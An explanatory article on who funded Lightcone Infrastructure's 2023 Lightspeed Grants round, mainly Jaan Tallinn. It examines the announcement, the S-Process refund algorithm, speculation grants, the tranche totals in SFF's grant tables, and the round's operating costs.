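# Who paid for Lightspeed Grants: Jaan Tallinn, other donors and Lightcone Infrastructure

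## What the launch documents said about the funders

Lightspeed Grants was a round of charitable grants that Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran in 2023. It supported projects meant to reduce existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects), and most of them dealt with artificial intelligence. Lightcone announced a budget of $5 million and awarded about $9.6 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), a closely related grantmaking body. The main funder was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor. It is less clear whether anyone else paid for the grants.

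### Tallinn, Lightcone and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype, the internet calling service, and Kazaa, a file-sharing program. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Jaan Tallinn*, he also helped found the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and he gives money to other organisations that work on AI safety and global catastrophes.

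Tallinn has also invested in AI companies, including DeepMind. In early 2021 he was one of the people Dario Amodei approached to invest in a new company, Anthropic, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026). Tallinn then led a $124 million investment round. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, published a few weeks before Lightspeed Grants opened, reports that he had mixed feelings about Anthropic: he liked having a company focused on safety, but "this is proliferation". Instead of taking a seat on Anthropic's board, he looked for someone he trusted to represent his concerns there.

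Much of Tallinn's giving also relies on other people's judgement, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects applications, has a changing group of independent assessors evaluate them, and recommends grants to donors, who decide what to pay. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that had received the money from Tallinn. Donors publish their priorities to guide the assessors, who may also support applications outside them. In SFF's method, the S-Process, each assessor estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant organisation, and an algorithm turns those estimates into grant amounts.

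Lightcone's programmers had written the app that runs the S-Process. Its leader, Oliver Habryka, had spent more than five years making grants at SFF and at the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and leaves the choice of grants to its managers. Lightcone is best known for running LessWrong, a web forum for discussing rationality and AI risk, and it also runs the AI Alignment Forum. It operated shared offices in 2022 and early 2023, and by mid-2023 it was repairing the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley to turn it into a campus.

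### The announcement and the case it made to donors

In early June 2023, Habryka's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023) set the budget at $5 million for the round "and (probably) more in future rounds". Individuals, nonprofits and projects without a charitable sponsor could apply for anything from $5,000 to $5 million. The form was supposed to take an hour or two, and Habryka aimed to answer everyone within 60 days, or within 14 days for applicants who opted into a faster track of "venture grants".

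He asked for projects in four areas: lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, preventing new biological pathogens, improving the reasoning of important decision-makers, and finding considerations that could change how people see the future. He listed seven earlier grants from SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund as examples. The smallest was $13,000 for a group of scientists developing self-administered COVID vaccines, and the largest was $524,000 for an AI safety research organisation. The seven grants averaged about $176,000, and at that size $5 million would have paid for fewer than thirty projects.

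So more donors would have been useful from the start. Near the top of the announcement, Habryka invited anyone who wanted "to join as a funder" to send an email. Further down he repeated the invitation, promised a reply within 24 hours, and explained why a donor might want to take part.

He began his argument with the options donors already had. They could look for projects among friends and acquaintances, which limited their choices. They could set up something like a foundation of their own. Or they could give to a pooled fund such as the Long-Term Future Fund, but then they gave up control and learned relatively little about where the money went, especially since the fund had been publishing fewer explanations of its grants. Lightspeed Grants would let donors read the applications themselves, defer to evaluators chosen by Lightcone or bring their own, and then fund the organisations directly.

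The other half of the argument concerned several donors considering the same project. Suppose a group needs $100,000 and two donors both like it. If neither knows about the other, each may send the full amount, giving the project an extra $100,000 that it does not need and that could have gone elsewhere. If they do know about each other, each has a reason to wait and see whether the other will pay first. Habryka called this "donor-chicken". Meanwhile, the applicant may spend months unable to plan or hire. The delay is worst for small experiments, where the wait can last longer than the work. A shared process addresses both problems, because an algorithm combines all the evaluators' preferences and divides the funding where they overlap.

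Habryka thought the timing was good too, because interest in existential risk from AI had recently risen and he expected many people to look for ways to give soon. One reader agreed, guessed that a centralised fundraising effort could bring in at least $10 million, and offered introductions. Habryka accepted, saying he had been planning to reach out to more potential funders now that the round was open. He thought it very likely that good applications would exceed the money available. The "(probably) more" for future rounds soon looked less certain. When a reader later asked whether the round would run again soon, the answer in the comments was "Probably not", with a prediction market giving a 30% chance of another round before the end of 2024.

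The launch material names two other organisations in financial roles, neither of them as a donor. Habryka wrote that Hack Club Bank would act as fiscal sponsor where necessary, receiving grants on behalf of projects without charitable status and passing the money on. A listing in Lightcone's own words on Granted AI, a directory of grant opportunities, names EA Funds as the fiscal sponsor instead. The discrepancy affects how the money reached some applicants, not where it came from.

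### Why run a second round with the same main funder?

In the comments under the announcement, Ian David Moss wrote that he was "super confused" about how Lightspeed Grants related to SFF. Tallinn was the primary funder of both, although the Future of Life Institute was also taking part in SFF's current round. The method sounded like the S-Process, with about five evaluators and an app from Lightcone. The venture grants also seemed to draw on SFF, since the people making them would spend balances they already held in its speculation grants programme. That programme lets one authorised person make a fast grant alone. As far as Moss could tell, the main difference was speed. He asked whether there were others, and whether organisations applying to SFF should also apply to Lightspeed Grants.

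The two rounds overlapped closely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) set a deadline of 27 June, nine days before Lightcone's, and estimated that the round would distribute between $9 million and $21 million. SFF told applicants much more than Lightcone did about who was paying. It named two Funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, and said each was providing a statement of priorities. Grants to for-profit companies, which SFF was accepting for the first time, would come mostly or entirely from Tallinn, and the institute would pay for none of them. Habryka's four focus areas were Lightcone's own view of where a project could do the most good, and he attached no donor's name to any of them.

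Habryka agreed with most of what Moss had noticed. He described Lightspeed Grants as "a kind of spinoff" of SFF, with many similarities behind the scenes in this first round. He thought applicants would already find the experience quite different, and that later rounds would diverge much more once Lightcone controlled the whole product. He also planned a separate programme for venture grants, and was using SFF's at first because it was quicker. None of the evaluators, however, had taken part in SFF's previous round or would take part in its next one, so an applicant to both would get two independent evaluations, and Habryka thought that applying to both made "a pretty large difference".

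His second reason for the spinoff was to create more competition between ways of distributing funds "for Jaan and other funders". The competition would be between methods and the people who operate them, though the donors may be the same. Someone in Tallinn's position could split a year's donations between two panels and compare what each found, which explains a second round that would otherwise look redundant. The $5 million was therefore not necessarily an addition to what Tallinn would have given that year, since some or all of it might have gone out through SFF anyway. Habryka did not address that point in the announcement or in his reply to Moss.

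### What "primary funder" leaves open

The announcement describes Tallinn's role in one sentence: "Our primary funder for this round is Jaan Tallinn." Taken literally, "primary" implies at least one other funder. Other passages also suggest this, since Lightcone chose its evaluators "in collaboration with our funders" and the reply to Moss mentions "other funders". But the wording would fit just as well if Tallinn had supplied all the money up to that point and Lightcone hoped others would join before the decisions in August. This second reading seems at least as likely, because Habryka was inviting donors in the same announcement and still planning to approach more. The Granted AI listing has the same sentence about Tallinn, word for word, so it adds no independent support for either reading.

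Habryka also did not say how much of the $5 million would come from Tallinn. The $5 million was not a binding pledge, because funders could change their amounts or withdraw after seeing the evaluations. He also did not mention who would pay the costs of running the round, such as staff time, which are separate from the grants.

At least one applicant took the money to be essentially Tallinn's. Austin Chen applied on behalf of Manifund, which gives individuals budgets to make their own grants, and asked for money to support five to twenty "offbeat" people in that role. He wondered whether the request was out of scope for Lightspeed Grants and whether Manifund should "reach out to Jaan directly instead". Chen had no evident access to the round's accounts, so his question is evidence only of how the funding looked from outside.

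An October 2023 overview of funding in AI safety and effective altruism (the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources) listed Lightspeed Grants among five new grantmaking bodies and described it as "partly funded by Jaan Tallinn". "Partly" is a stronger claim than Habryka's, because it asserts that someone else paid as well, yet the overview named no one else. A footnote went back to calling Tallinn the "primary funder", and the overview acknowledged taking many of its data points at face value. "Partly" is most likely a loose paraphrase of the launch announcement. According to the overview, four of the five new bodies were together committing $8.5 million to $9.7 million that year, including $5 million from Lightspeed Grants. It warned that it was unclear how much of the total was additional money, since some came from people who had supported similar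 work before, such as Tallinn.

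## How funders and evaluators shared the decisions

Habryka announced in advance who would decide where the money went, whoever supplied it. Lightcone and the funders looked for about five evaluators who reasoned well and knew many of the applicants or their referees. The evaluators judged the projects, and the funders decided how much money each evaluator would direct. An algorithm then combined these choices into a list of grants.

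### What each side controlled

Evaluators used a graphical tool to draw a curve for each project, rather than giving it a single score. The curve showed how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding. For a six-month study that needs $50,000, the curve might start high and drop to zero at $50,000, while an established organisation's curve might start lower and fall slowly. Together, the curves determine the order in which an evaluator's money is spent, with each successive dollar going to the project where it does the most good.

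Funders set the evaluators' budgets, reviewed their reasoning, and could change or withdraw their contributions at the end. Evaluators therefore had much influence over which projects got money but could not commit a funder to paying. Lightcone ran the software and helped pick the evaluators, but the announcement described no budget for Lightcone itself to direct.

Tallinn would probably not have given less overall if he had pulled out of Lightspeed Grants. He had made a concrete commitment in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge* covering his giving from 2020 to 2024, so he could have given the money to other projects instead.

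Outsiders had less information than the funders did, because the announcement named none of the evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls its evaluators "Recommenders", publishes the names of those who agree to it. Its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), which covers the round before Lightspeed Grants, names the three of six who agreed: Olle Häggström, Steve Omohundro and Daniel Kokotajlo.

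### The algorithm

A footnote to the launch announcement explains the calculation. The software first works out what each evaluator would fund if nobody else were taking part. Where several evaluators have paid for the same part of a project's budget, it gives each of them a refund. They spend the refunds on whatever they would fund next, still ignoring the other evaluators. This can create new overlaps, so the software repeats the calculation until the refunds reach zero or become very small.

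If *n* evaluators have funded the same dollar, each gets back (*n* − 1)/*n* of it and pays the other 1/*n*. In Habryka's example, four evaluators each give an organisation $1,000. Each gets $750 back, so the organisation receives $1,000 instead of $4,000.

Suppose, for example, that a funder gives evaluators A and B $300,000 each to direct. Both would give project X $200,000 before funding anything else. A would spend the rest on project Y, and B would spend it on project Z. Without refunds, X would receive $400,000, twice what either evaluator wanted, and Y and Z would receive $100,000 each. The algorithm instead returns $100,000 to each evaluator, which A gives to Y and B gives to Z. No overlap remains, and each project ends up with $200,000.

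Suppose the funder reads the evaluations, finds A more convincing and moves $100,000 from B's budget to A's. X still gets $200,000, because both evaluators still rank it first. Y's grant rises to $300,000 and Z's falls to $100,000, without the funder having to assess either project.

The repetition matters most when evaluators agree. If A and B had identical lists, they would each get back $150,000 after the first pass, $75,000 after the second, $37,500 after the third, and so on. With the original $300,000, these refunds would give each evaluator $600,000 in total, so the pair would get as far down their list as one person with the combined budget. The same holds for *n* evaluators with identical lists and equal budgets of *b*. Each pass returns a share *r* = (*n* − 1)/*n* of the money, so each evaluator's total is *b*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *nb*. With five evaluators, *r* is 0.8 and the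 refunds shrink by only 20% per pass, which is a practical reason to stop once they are small.

The refund rule differs slightly from the method that the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes for its own round, in which the algorithm takes turns distributing money for each evaluator. Both methods give the same answer in the example above, but they can differ when two people want the same project and one wants it more. Suppose B instead wanted to fund Z first, then X, then a fourth project, W. If A and B take turns spending equal amounts, A will pay for all of X while B pays for Z, and B's last $100,000 will go to W. Under the refund rule, B pays half the cost of X even though A wanted it more, and A's savings go to Y.

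### Did the rules favour good judgement?

Habryka wrote that the process relied on "a number of somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible assumptions". He did not list them, but the calculation depends on evaluators reporting what they would do if they were deciding alone. In the invented example, A has a reason to misreport this, because A could leave X off the list, trust B to fund it, and spend the full $300,000 on Y.

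| Invented example | X receives | Y receives | Z receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B have $300,000 each and report honestly | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| The funder moves $100,000 from B to A | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Budgets are equal, but A leaves X off the list | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Budgets are equal, but both leave X off | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

If A hides an interest in X, Y gains as much as it would if the funder had moved $100,000 into A's budget. If B also hides an interest in X, X gets nothing, even though both thought it was the best project. This is the "donor-chicken" problem with evaluators in place of donors. The main protection was that funders reviewed the evaluators' reasoning before deciding how much to contribute, so an evaluator who had praised X in conversation but left it off the list would have been taking a risk.

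SFF's version of the software also assumes that the value of an extra dollar stays level or falls as a project gets more money. This suits an organisation that can always hire one more person, but it fits poorly for a researcher who can take a year off with $80,000 and can do nothing useful with $40,000.

The design also favours projects that one evaluator strongly supports over projects that all of them moderately like. If five evaluators have equal budgets and one ranks an odd project first, it gets funded even if the other four think it worthless. A project just below the point where the money runs out on all five lists gets nothing, although its average rating may be higher. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says this is deliberate and warns readers not to take its grants as the group's average opinion.

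Other grantmakers have used similar approaches. Grand Challenges, a family of grant programmes for global health and development, has used a "champion-based review" in which one panel member alone can mark a proposal for funding. This is meant to raise the chance of funding transformational ideas, which a committee might reject if most members have doubts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its approach "hits-based giving", meaning that a few great successes can justify many failures, and acknowledges that the results of each round depend on who reviews it.

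The drawback is that one evaluator's mistake can get a harmful project funded. Under the refund rule, four evaluators who think a project is harmful cannot outvote a fifth who likes it. They can try to persuade that person, or persuade the funders to move money elsewhere. In SFF's rounds they can also publicly disown a grant, which puts an asterisk beside it in the published list. Neither of SFF's 2023 rounds produced an asterisk, but that is only mildly reassuring, since it could mean either that nobody objected strongly or that people who objected preferred to stay quiet. The trade-off still looks reasonable for small grants to unknown researchers, which a committee might never discuss, but it is harder to defend for a large grant that could do damage.

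### What was left to coordinate with one main funder?

Tallinn supplied most or all of the money, so there was little donor chicken (funders each waiting for others to pay first) for the algorithm to prevent within the round.

The refunds were still needed because they operate between evaluators. In the invented example, a single funder provides all $600,000, and without refunds X would still get twice the intended amount. Separate budgets let one donor use several people's judgement without requiring them to agree. The donor can also compare their choices before paying for any of them.

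SFF has used the S-Process in this way both before and after Lightspeed Grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists Tallinn as the only funder, with six evaluators, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) again lists him as the only funder, with twelve evaluators divided among three tracks. Using the S-Process therefore isn't evidence that Lightspeed Grants had a second donor. But it did allow anyone who accepted Habryka's invitation to join without a redesign, by assigning money to the same evaluators or bringing a new one.

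### Venture grants

Applicants who could not wait for the main round could tick a box allowing venture grants and explain the urgency. Individual members of SFF's speculation grants programme then decided on these grants. Lightcone was borrowing the members' balances for this round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Tallinn had picked that group the year before. According to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, about twenty volunteers could each approve grants from a combined budget of roughly $4 million. Their tastes varied, and an early list of grants includes both $150,000 for a language model safety fund and $30,000 for a mathematics circle in Eugene, Oregon. The combined budget had grown to about $10 million by the time SFF advertised the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum. Habryka had designed the programme's process and software with the researcher Andrew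 Critch.

These budgets are entries in a spreadsheet, and no money passes to the grantors. A February 2025 version of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* explains how the budgets change, using the example of a grantor called Alice. She starts with $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the "Beta Institute", which leaves her with $150,000. In the next full round, the evaluators estimate what that grant was worth relative to the most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in the round. Suppose they estimate $33,000. Tallinn also chooses a total sum for topping up the grantors' budgets, and the software divides it in proportion to the estimated value of their grants. If that sum is three times the combined value of the grants, Alice's budget grows by $99,000 to $249,000.

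SFF deducts the institute's $50,000 speculation grant from any amount recommended in the full round. If that amount is $120,000, SFF recommends a further $70,000. If it is only $30,000, the institute keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more. For several organisations in the Lightspeed table, an earlier speculation grant replaced some or all of a later award.

Lightspeed Grants followed the same principle. Habryka said that the round would evaluate every venture grant and raise or lower the grantor's budget according to the value the grant had produced, though he gave no formula. Tallinn probably funded the balances as well, since he was the programme's sole donor by 2025 and SFF had described him as its primary funder when it chose the grantors in 2022.

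Rewarding grantors with larger budgets can encourage gambling. A reader of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) forum notice imagined a grant that had a 10% chance of looking better than all the other speculation grants combined, but could do enough accidental harm to be a bad bet overall. If a grant's value can never count as less than zero, a grantor who wants a bigger budget should make the bet anyway. A success would earn the grantor most of the money for topping up budgets, while a disaster would cost the grantor only the amount spent. The 2025 rules list no penalty beyond that loss, so the objection still seems sound for anyone who cares mainly about budget size. However, SFF lets grantors ignore the reward and fund projects that are unlikely to be valued in the next round.

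Lightcone also ran out of time for the fast track. Habryka had been "quite confident" of answering everyone around the start of August, but he was much less sure what the 14-day promise would mean in practice and thought it might lead to many rejections. On 29 July, Lightcone emailed the more than 200 applicants who had asked for both a venture grant and consideration in the main round. It told them that venture granting was over and that any further awards would come from the full evaluation, probably in mid-August.

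### Lightspeed decided first

Tallinn risked duplicating his own grants because the two rounds he funded, Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round for the second half of 2023, drew similar applicants. To avoid giving too much to people who had applied to both, SFF waited for the Lightspeed amounts and used them in its own calculation.

Applicants to both rounds therefore got two independent evaluations, as Habryka had promised Moss, but the second funding decision depended on the first, because SFF's evaluators were deciding what a project should receive on top of its Lightspeed award. Sometimes they added very little. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group got $231,500 through Lightspeed Grants and another $12,000 from Tallinn through SFF. FAR AI, a research organisation, got $472,577 through Lightspeed and still received $404,000 through SFF. Because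 Lightspeed decided first, its evaluators had the first choice of projects, while SFF's could see which gaps remained.

Tallinn could also make grants that neither group had chosen. Before SFF's round had finished, he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tegmark, a physicist, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute with him. SFF's process later recommended $223,000 for the same group, but Tallinn's grant replaced that recommendation because it was already larger. SFF's rules allow funders to make grants that the process did not endorse. Lightspeed's published rules neither mentioned nor prevented such grants, so a funder who disagreed with the evaluators could give less through the round and pay an applicant directly.

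## What the grant records show about the money

The fullest record of the Lightspeed awards is in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) announcement of its own grant round for the second half of 2023, which included the Lightspeed grants at Tallinn's request. SFF expected the grants to total $21.29 million. Lightspeed Grants had recommended $9.62 million of this, and SFF's own process had recommended $9.16 million. The remaining $2.51 million was the part of speculation grants and Tallinn's gift to MIT that exceeded the recommendations.

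Lightspeed therefore recommended slightly more money than the SFF round it grew out of. SFF's round alone would have been at the bottom of its $9 million to $21 million estimate. Together, the two rounds and the extra grants totaled slightly more than $21 million.

### How to read a row

Each Lightspeed entry in SFF's table shows the whole award, followed in brackets by the part from Tranche 1, the first of two batches. The rest is from Tranche 2. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, has an entry of $401,627 with $195,500 in brackets, so its Tranche 2 award was $206,127. SFF's process recommended a further $164,000 from Tallinn, which brought Palisade's total to $565,627.

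Some rows can't simply be added up because of speculation grants. Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group, has a Lightspeed entry of $493,000, made up of $438,000 in Tranche 1 and $55,000 in Tranche 2. Its speculation grant of $275,000 was more than Tranche 2 and SFF's recommendation of zero combined, so it replaced both. Orthogonal was therefore due $713,000 (Tranche 1 plus the speculation grant), although adding up the row would give $768,000.

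Speculation grants replaced Tranche 2 awards in three other rows: $297,818 for the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, $76,000 for the Wytham Abbey conference venue and $22,125 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Including Orthogonal's $55,000, the total is $450,943. SFF includes this sum in Lightspeed's recommendations but credits the payments to speculation grants. So Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million, but only about $9.17 million of that should have reached recipients as Lightspeed grants.

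The column contains 95 awards totaling $9,623,415, which matches SFF's rounded total. The average award was about $101,000, but half were $54,900 or less, and the ten largest made up 37% of the money. Five were below $5,000, the smallest amount an applicant could request, and two of those were for $1,000. Awards this small look more like the result of an algorithm allocating leftover money than of someone considering an applicant's budget. Lightcone gave itself no money through Lightspeed, though SFF's process led to a recommendation that Tallinn give it $410,000 for general support.

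### The second tranche and the extra money

Tranche 1 alone was somewhat larger than the $5 million Lightcone had announced, and Tranche 2 then added almost $4 million.

| Part of the Lightspeed column | Awards | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tranche 1 | 68 | $5,669,156 |
| Tranche 2, increases to Tranche 1 awards | 51 | $2,035,832 |
| Tranche 2, projects with nothing in Tranche 1 | 27 | $1,918,427 |
| Whole column, counting each project once | 95 | $9,623,415 |

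Habryka later recalled that Lightcone ended up "getting more money", which led it to reverse some rejections. He did not say who provided the money, how much it was or when it arrived, and he did not mention tranches.

Tranche 2 was plausibly this later money, though that is only an inference. Tranche 1 is fairly close to the original budget, and the 27 projects that appear only in Tranche 2 could be ones Lightcone had first turned down. The increases for Tranche 1 projects also fit. If Lightcone reran the same evaluations with bigger budgets, the algorithm would go further down each evaluator's list, giving more to some projects it had already funded and funding others for the first time. Eight of the Tranche 1 projects got exactly $1,000 more, which seems unlikely if someone chose each increase by hand.

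Alternatively, some of the 27 may have been waiting for an answer and not yet rejected. The extra $669,156 in Tranche 1 also suggests that the budget had already grown a little before the second batch. Habryka seems to have expected growth, since he guessed before the decisions were final that the round would distribute between $5 million and $10 million.

### How much did applicants ask for?

Lightcone received about 600 requests. The applicants' default requests totaled roughly $150 million, and their maximum requests about $350 million. The original $5 million would have covered about 3% of the default total, a figure that one rejected applicant mistook for the share of applications Lightcone could fund. The 95 awards eventually made amounted to about 16% of the requests by number and 6% of the default total.

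Most of the $150 million was probably never a realistic target. Habryka evaluated applications and found $15 million to $20 million of grants he would have made by the standard he had used at SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. He thought he could have found another $5 million to $10 million of the same quality with more time.

Tranche 1 would have covered between 28% and 38% of the grants Habryka had identified, and the full $9.62 million between 48% and 64%. Both ranges are generous, since they assume that every dollar went to a project he would have chosen, and other evaluators also had a say. By his estimate, Lightcone could have used another donor's $5 million without lowering its standards. The shortfall also helps explain the reversed rejections, since a project could have been rejected in the first batch only because the money had run out.

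### Does the table name another donor?

The table has only one column for Lightspeed money, headed "Jaan Tallinn via LSG". Three other columns cover the Future of Life Institute, Tallinn's grants through SFF, and Tallinn's grants through Survival and Flourishing .Com (SFC), which he used to fund for-profit companies. Adding up the columns, and then the extra grants, gives the following breakdown.

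| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $9,623,415 |
| Tallinn, through SFF | $7,101,000 |
| Tallinn, through SFC | $513,206 |
| Future of Life Institute | $1,548,000 |
| Speculation grants beyond the recommendations | $1,733,827 |
| Tallinn's MIT gift beyond the recommendation | $777,000 |
| Total | $21,296,448 |

The total is within $7,000 of SFF's published figure, a difference that could be rounding. The calculation also suggests that SFF treated speculation grants as Tallinn's money. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, had a speculation grant of $577,000, and SFF's process later recommended $60,000 for it from Tallinn and $769,000 from the Future of Life Institute. If SFF had compared the speculation grant with both recommendations, there would have been no excess. Reaching $2.51 million requires comparing the grant with Tallinn's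 $60,000 alone, which leaves an excess of $517,000. If SFF did treat speculation grants as Tallinn's money, the Future of Life Institute supplied about 7% of the $21.3 million and Tallinn supplied the rest, including all the money for Lightspeed.

The explanation above the table fits less well with a single donor. In it, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls Tallinn "the largest Funder in both the LSG and SFF rounds", which suggests that Lightspeed Grants had at least one other. It also says the two rounds had similar Funders. If so, the obvious candidate for a second Lightspeed donor is the Future of Life Institute, the only other Funder in SFF's round.

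The table probably isn't missing Lightspeed grants from another donor. SFF describes the first figure in each Lightspeed entry as the total amount of the grant, and the column adds up to the total SFF says Lightspeed recommended. Any second donor's contribution would therefore have to be inside the column, under Tallinn's name. That could have happened if, for example, someone gave a small amount and SFF named the column after the main donor. However, SFF kept the Future of Life Institute's money separate in the same table, even where both donors supported the same organisation.

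SFF was describing two rounds in one sentence, and "largest" was correct for its own round. The writer may have let the word cover Lightspeed as well, without meaning that Lightspeed had any smaller donors.

A second record supports Tallinn as the source of part of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) keeps a running list of all its grants, with a source for each one. For the second half of 2023, the list gives $370,000 from Tallinn to Palisade, which is the rounded sum of $206,127 from Tranche 2 and $164,000 from SFF. It gives $55,000 for Orthogonal, exactly its Tranche 2 award. The same pattern holds for the other organisations with Tranche 2 awards, 23 in all, and the source is always Tallinn. Their Tranche 2 awards total $1,997,259, about half of the tranche.

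SFF names other donors in this list when there are any. It credits four grants from the same round to the Future of Life Institute as well as Tallinn, and in 2021 it listed grants from Jed McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation. A second donor to those Tranche 2 awards would normally have appeared there. The list leaves out all of Tranche 1 and the Tranche 2 awards to individuals and small projects. SFF attributes these omitted awards, which total $7.63 million, to Tallinn only through the column heading.

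If Tranche 2 was the extra money Habryka mentioned, at least half of it seems to have come from his existing donor. A smaller contributor could still have paid for part of Tranche 1, but no amount in the table can be attributed to such a person.

### Tallinn's own figures for 2023

In *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*, posted on LessWrong under his first name (jaan, 2024), Tallinn put his grants for the year at $44 million, or $43.2 million without software development and administration. If all the Lightspeed awards belong to that year, they were about 22% of the $44 million.

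A reader copied the ten largest donations from Tallinn's website into the comments. They range from $2.8 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation to $909,000 for the Center for AI Safety, and none is a lump sum for Lightspeed Grants. Lightcone is listed at $1,733,000, but that is the amount SFF had recommended for Lightcone's general support in the first half of the year. Tallinn therefore probably did not give Lightcone several million dollars to distribute. He more likely paid for the awards separately, which would match Habryka's promise that donors would fund projects directly.

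The entry for the Center for AI Safety also ties a Lightspeed award to Tallinn's own accounts. SFF's process recommended $893,000 for the centre and Lightspeed recommended $16,154, all of it in Tranche 2. The total, $909,154, matches the donation in Tallinn's accounts to the nearest thousand dollars. The $16,154 is a tiny part of the Lightspeed money, but its attribution to Tallinn comes from him as well as from SFF.

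Tallinn gave far more in 2023 than his pledge required. He had promised to fund grants worth at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. That price was $1,190.03, so the pledge came to $23.8 million. Even without the Lightspeed awards, he would have exceeded it by roughly $10 million. If Lightspeed had not existed, he might well have given the same money to other projects, but the pledge would not have required it.

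Tallinn (2025) reports in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he funded $51 million of grants in 2024, exceeding his $42 million commitment and completing his five-year pledge.

### Conflicting totals and a missing list

Lightcone has given two other totals for the round: about $8 million, on a Manifund fundraising page, and later around $10 million, from Habryka. The $10 million figure is easily explained as $9.62 million rounded up, but $8 million is well below both that total and the $9.17 million that remains after the speculation grants replaced some awards.

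Lightcone's figure may be lower because it leaves out the awards that SFF counts in its running list. Subtracting those from the Lightspeed column leaves $7,626,156, which rounds to $8 million. But Lightcone did not show how it reached its figure, so the match could be a coincidence. The difference could also come from grants that recipients declined or never collected, or from an imprecise memory. SFF's total is the best figure for the amount recommended, because it is the only one that anybody can check award by award. It is less certain as a measure of what recipients eventually received.

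The table also lacks a receiving charity and a purpose for 68 of the 95 awards, worth $4.68 million. Both columns contain only "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". Many of these awards have short labels, such as "Carey AI Safety Research" or "Van Nostrand Vegan Nutrition", which give the general subject but not what the money was supposed to buy or whether a fiscal sponsor handled the payment.

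When someone compiling a list of AI safety funding could not find the Lightspeed awards on the program's website, Habryka confirmed that they were in SFF's table. He said that Lightcone should have published its own, but that this had seemed less important once SFF had included the awards. He added that Lightcone might soon release a retrospective on the round.

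## What the operator said about costs and other donors

The money for grants was separate from the money for running the round. When a reader asked what Lightspeed Grants had cost, Habryka said that Lightcone had paid each of its five evaluators an honorarium of $20,000, or $100,000 in all. He said the round had also taken about eight months of staff time, much of it his own.

### What the round cost

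The cost of the staff time is hard to estimate. Habryka drew no salary, because he was donating more to Lightcone than it would have paid him, but he thought his time was worth about $700,000 a year to the organisation. Eight months at that rate comes to about $467,000. A later Lightcone budget had $1.4 million for six core staff, an average of about $233,000 each, or about $156,000 for eight months. The real figure is probably between the two.

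| Item | Amount | Share of the $9.62 million in awards |
|---|---|---|
| Honoraria for five evaluators | $100,000 | 1.0% |
| Eight months of staff time at average pay | about $156,000 | 1.6% |
| Eight months at Habryka's value for his own time | about $467,000 | 4.9% |
| Yearly funding Habryka wanted before running more rounds | about $500,000 | 5.2% |

Including the honoraria, the round cost somewhere between $256,000 and $567,000, or 3% to 6% of what it awarded. That is roughly $430 to $940 for each of some 600 applications, which seems cheap for reviewing hundreds of small, unfamiliar projects. The $500,000 was a yearly figure, so a second round of the same size that year would have halved it as a share of the grants.

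The same reader asked who had paid for operations. Habryka discussed the costs in his reply but didn't say who paid them. Tallinn's total for 2023 included about $800,000 for software development and administration. Some of that could have gone to Lightcone, but the category is too broad to tell.

Recipients without charitable status may have had a further cost, because they needed a fiscal sponsor (Hack Club Bank according to the launch post, EA Funds according to Lightcone's website text). Habryka has said such sponsors usually charge 6% to 12%. If the fee came out of the grant, someone with the median award of $54,900 would have lost about $3,300 to $6,600.

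### Why no second round followed

Habryka said that funding was one of the big bottlenecks. He had $5 million to give away at the start of the round and more later, but little to pay the people doing the work. He named one organisation that had turned him down, Open Philanthropy, which had told Lightcone that it would pay only for LessWrong. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

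The grant record mostly supports his account. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Lightcone, totaling $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects", and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023), a record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, dates the award to October 2023, about two months after Lightspeed's main decisions were due.

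"Nothing but LessWrong" is therefore slightly too strong, since Lightcone could use some of the larger grant to explore new projects and also got an exit grant for the rest of its work. But Lightspeed was already running, so it fits better with the work that Open Philanthropy was ceasing to fund. Even if Lightcone had spent the whole exit grant on Lightspeed, it would not have covered one year at Habryka's figure of $500,000, and Lightcone also had a large venue to keep open.

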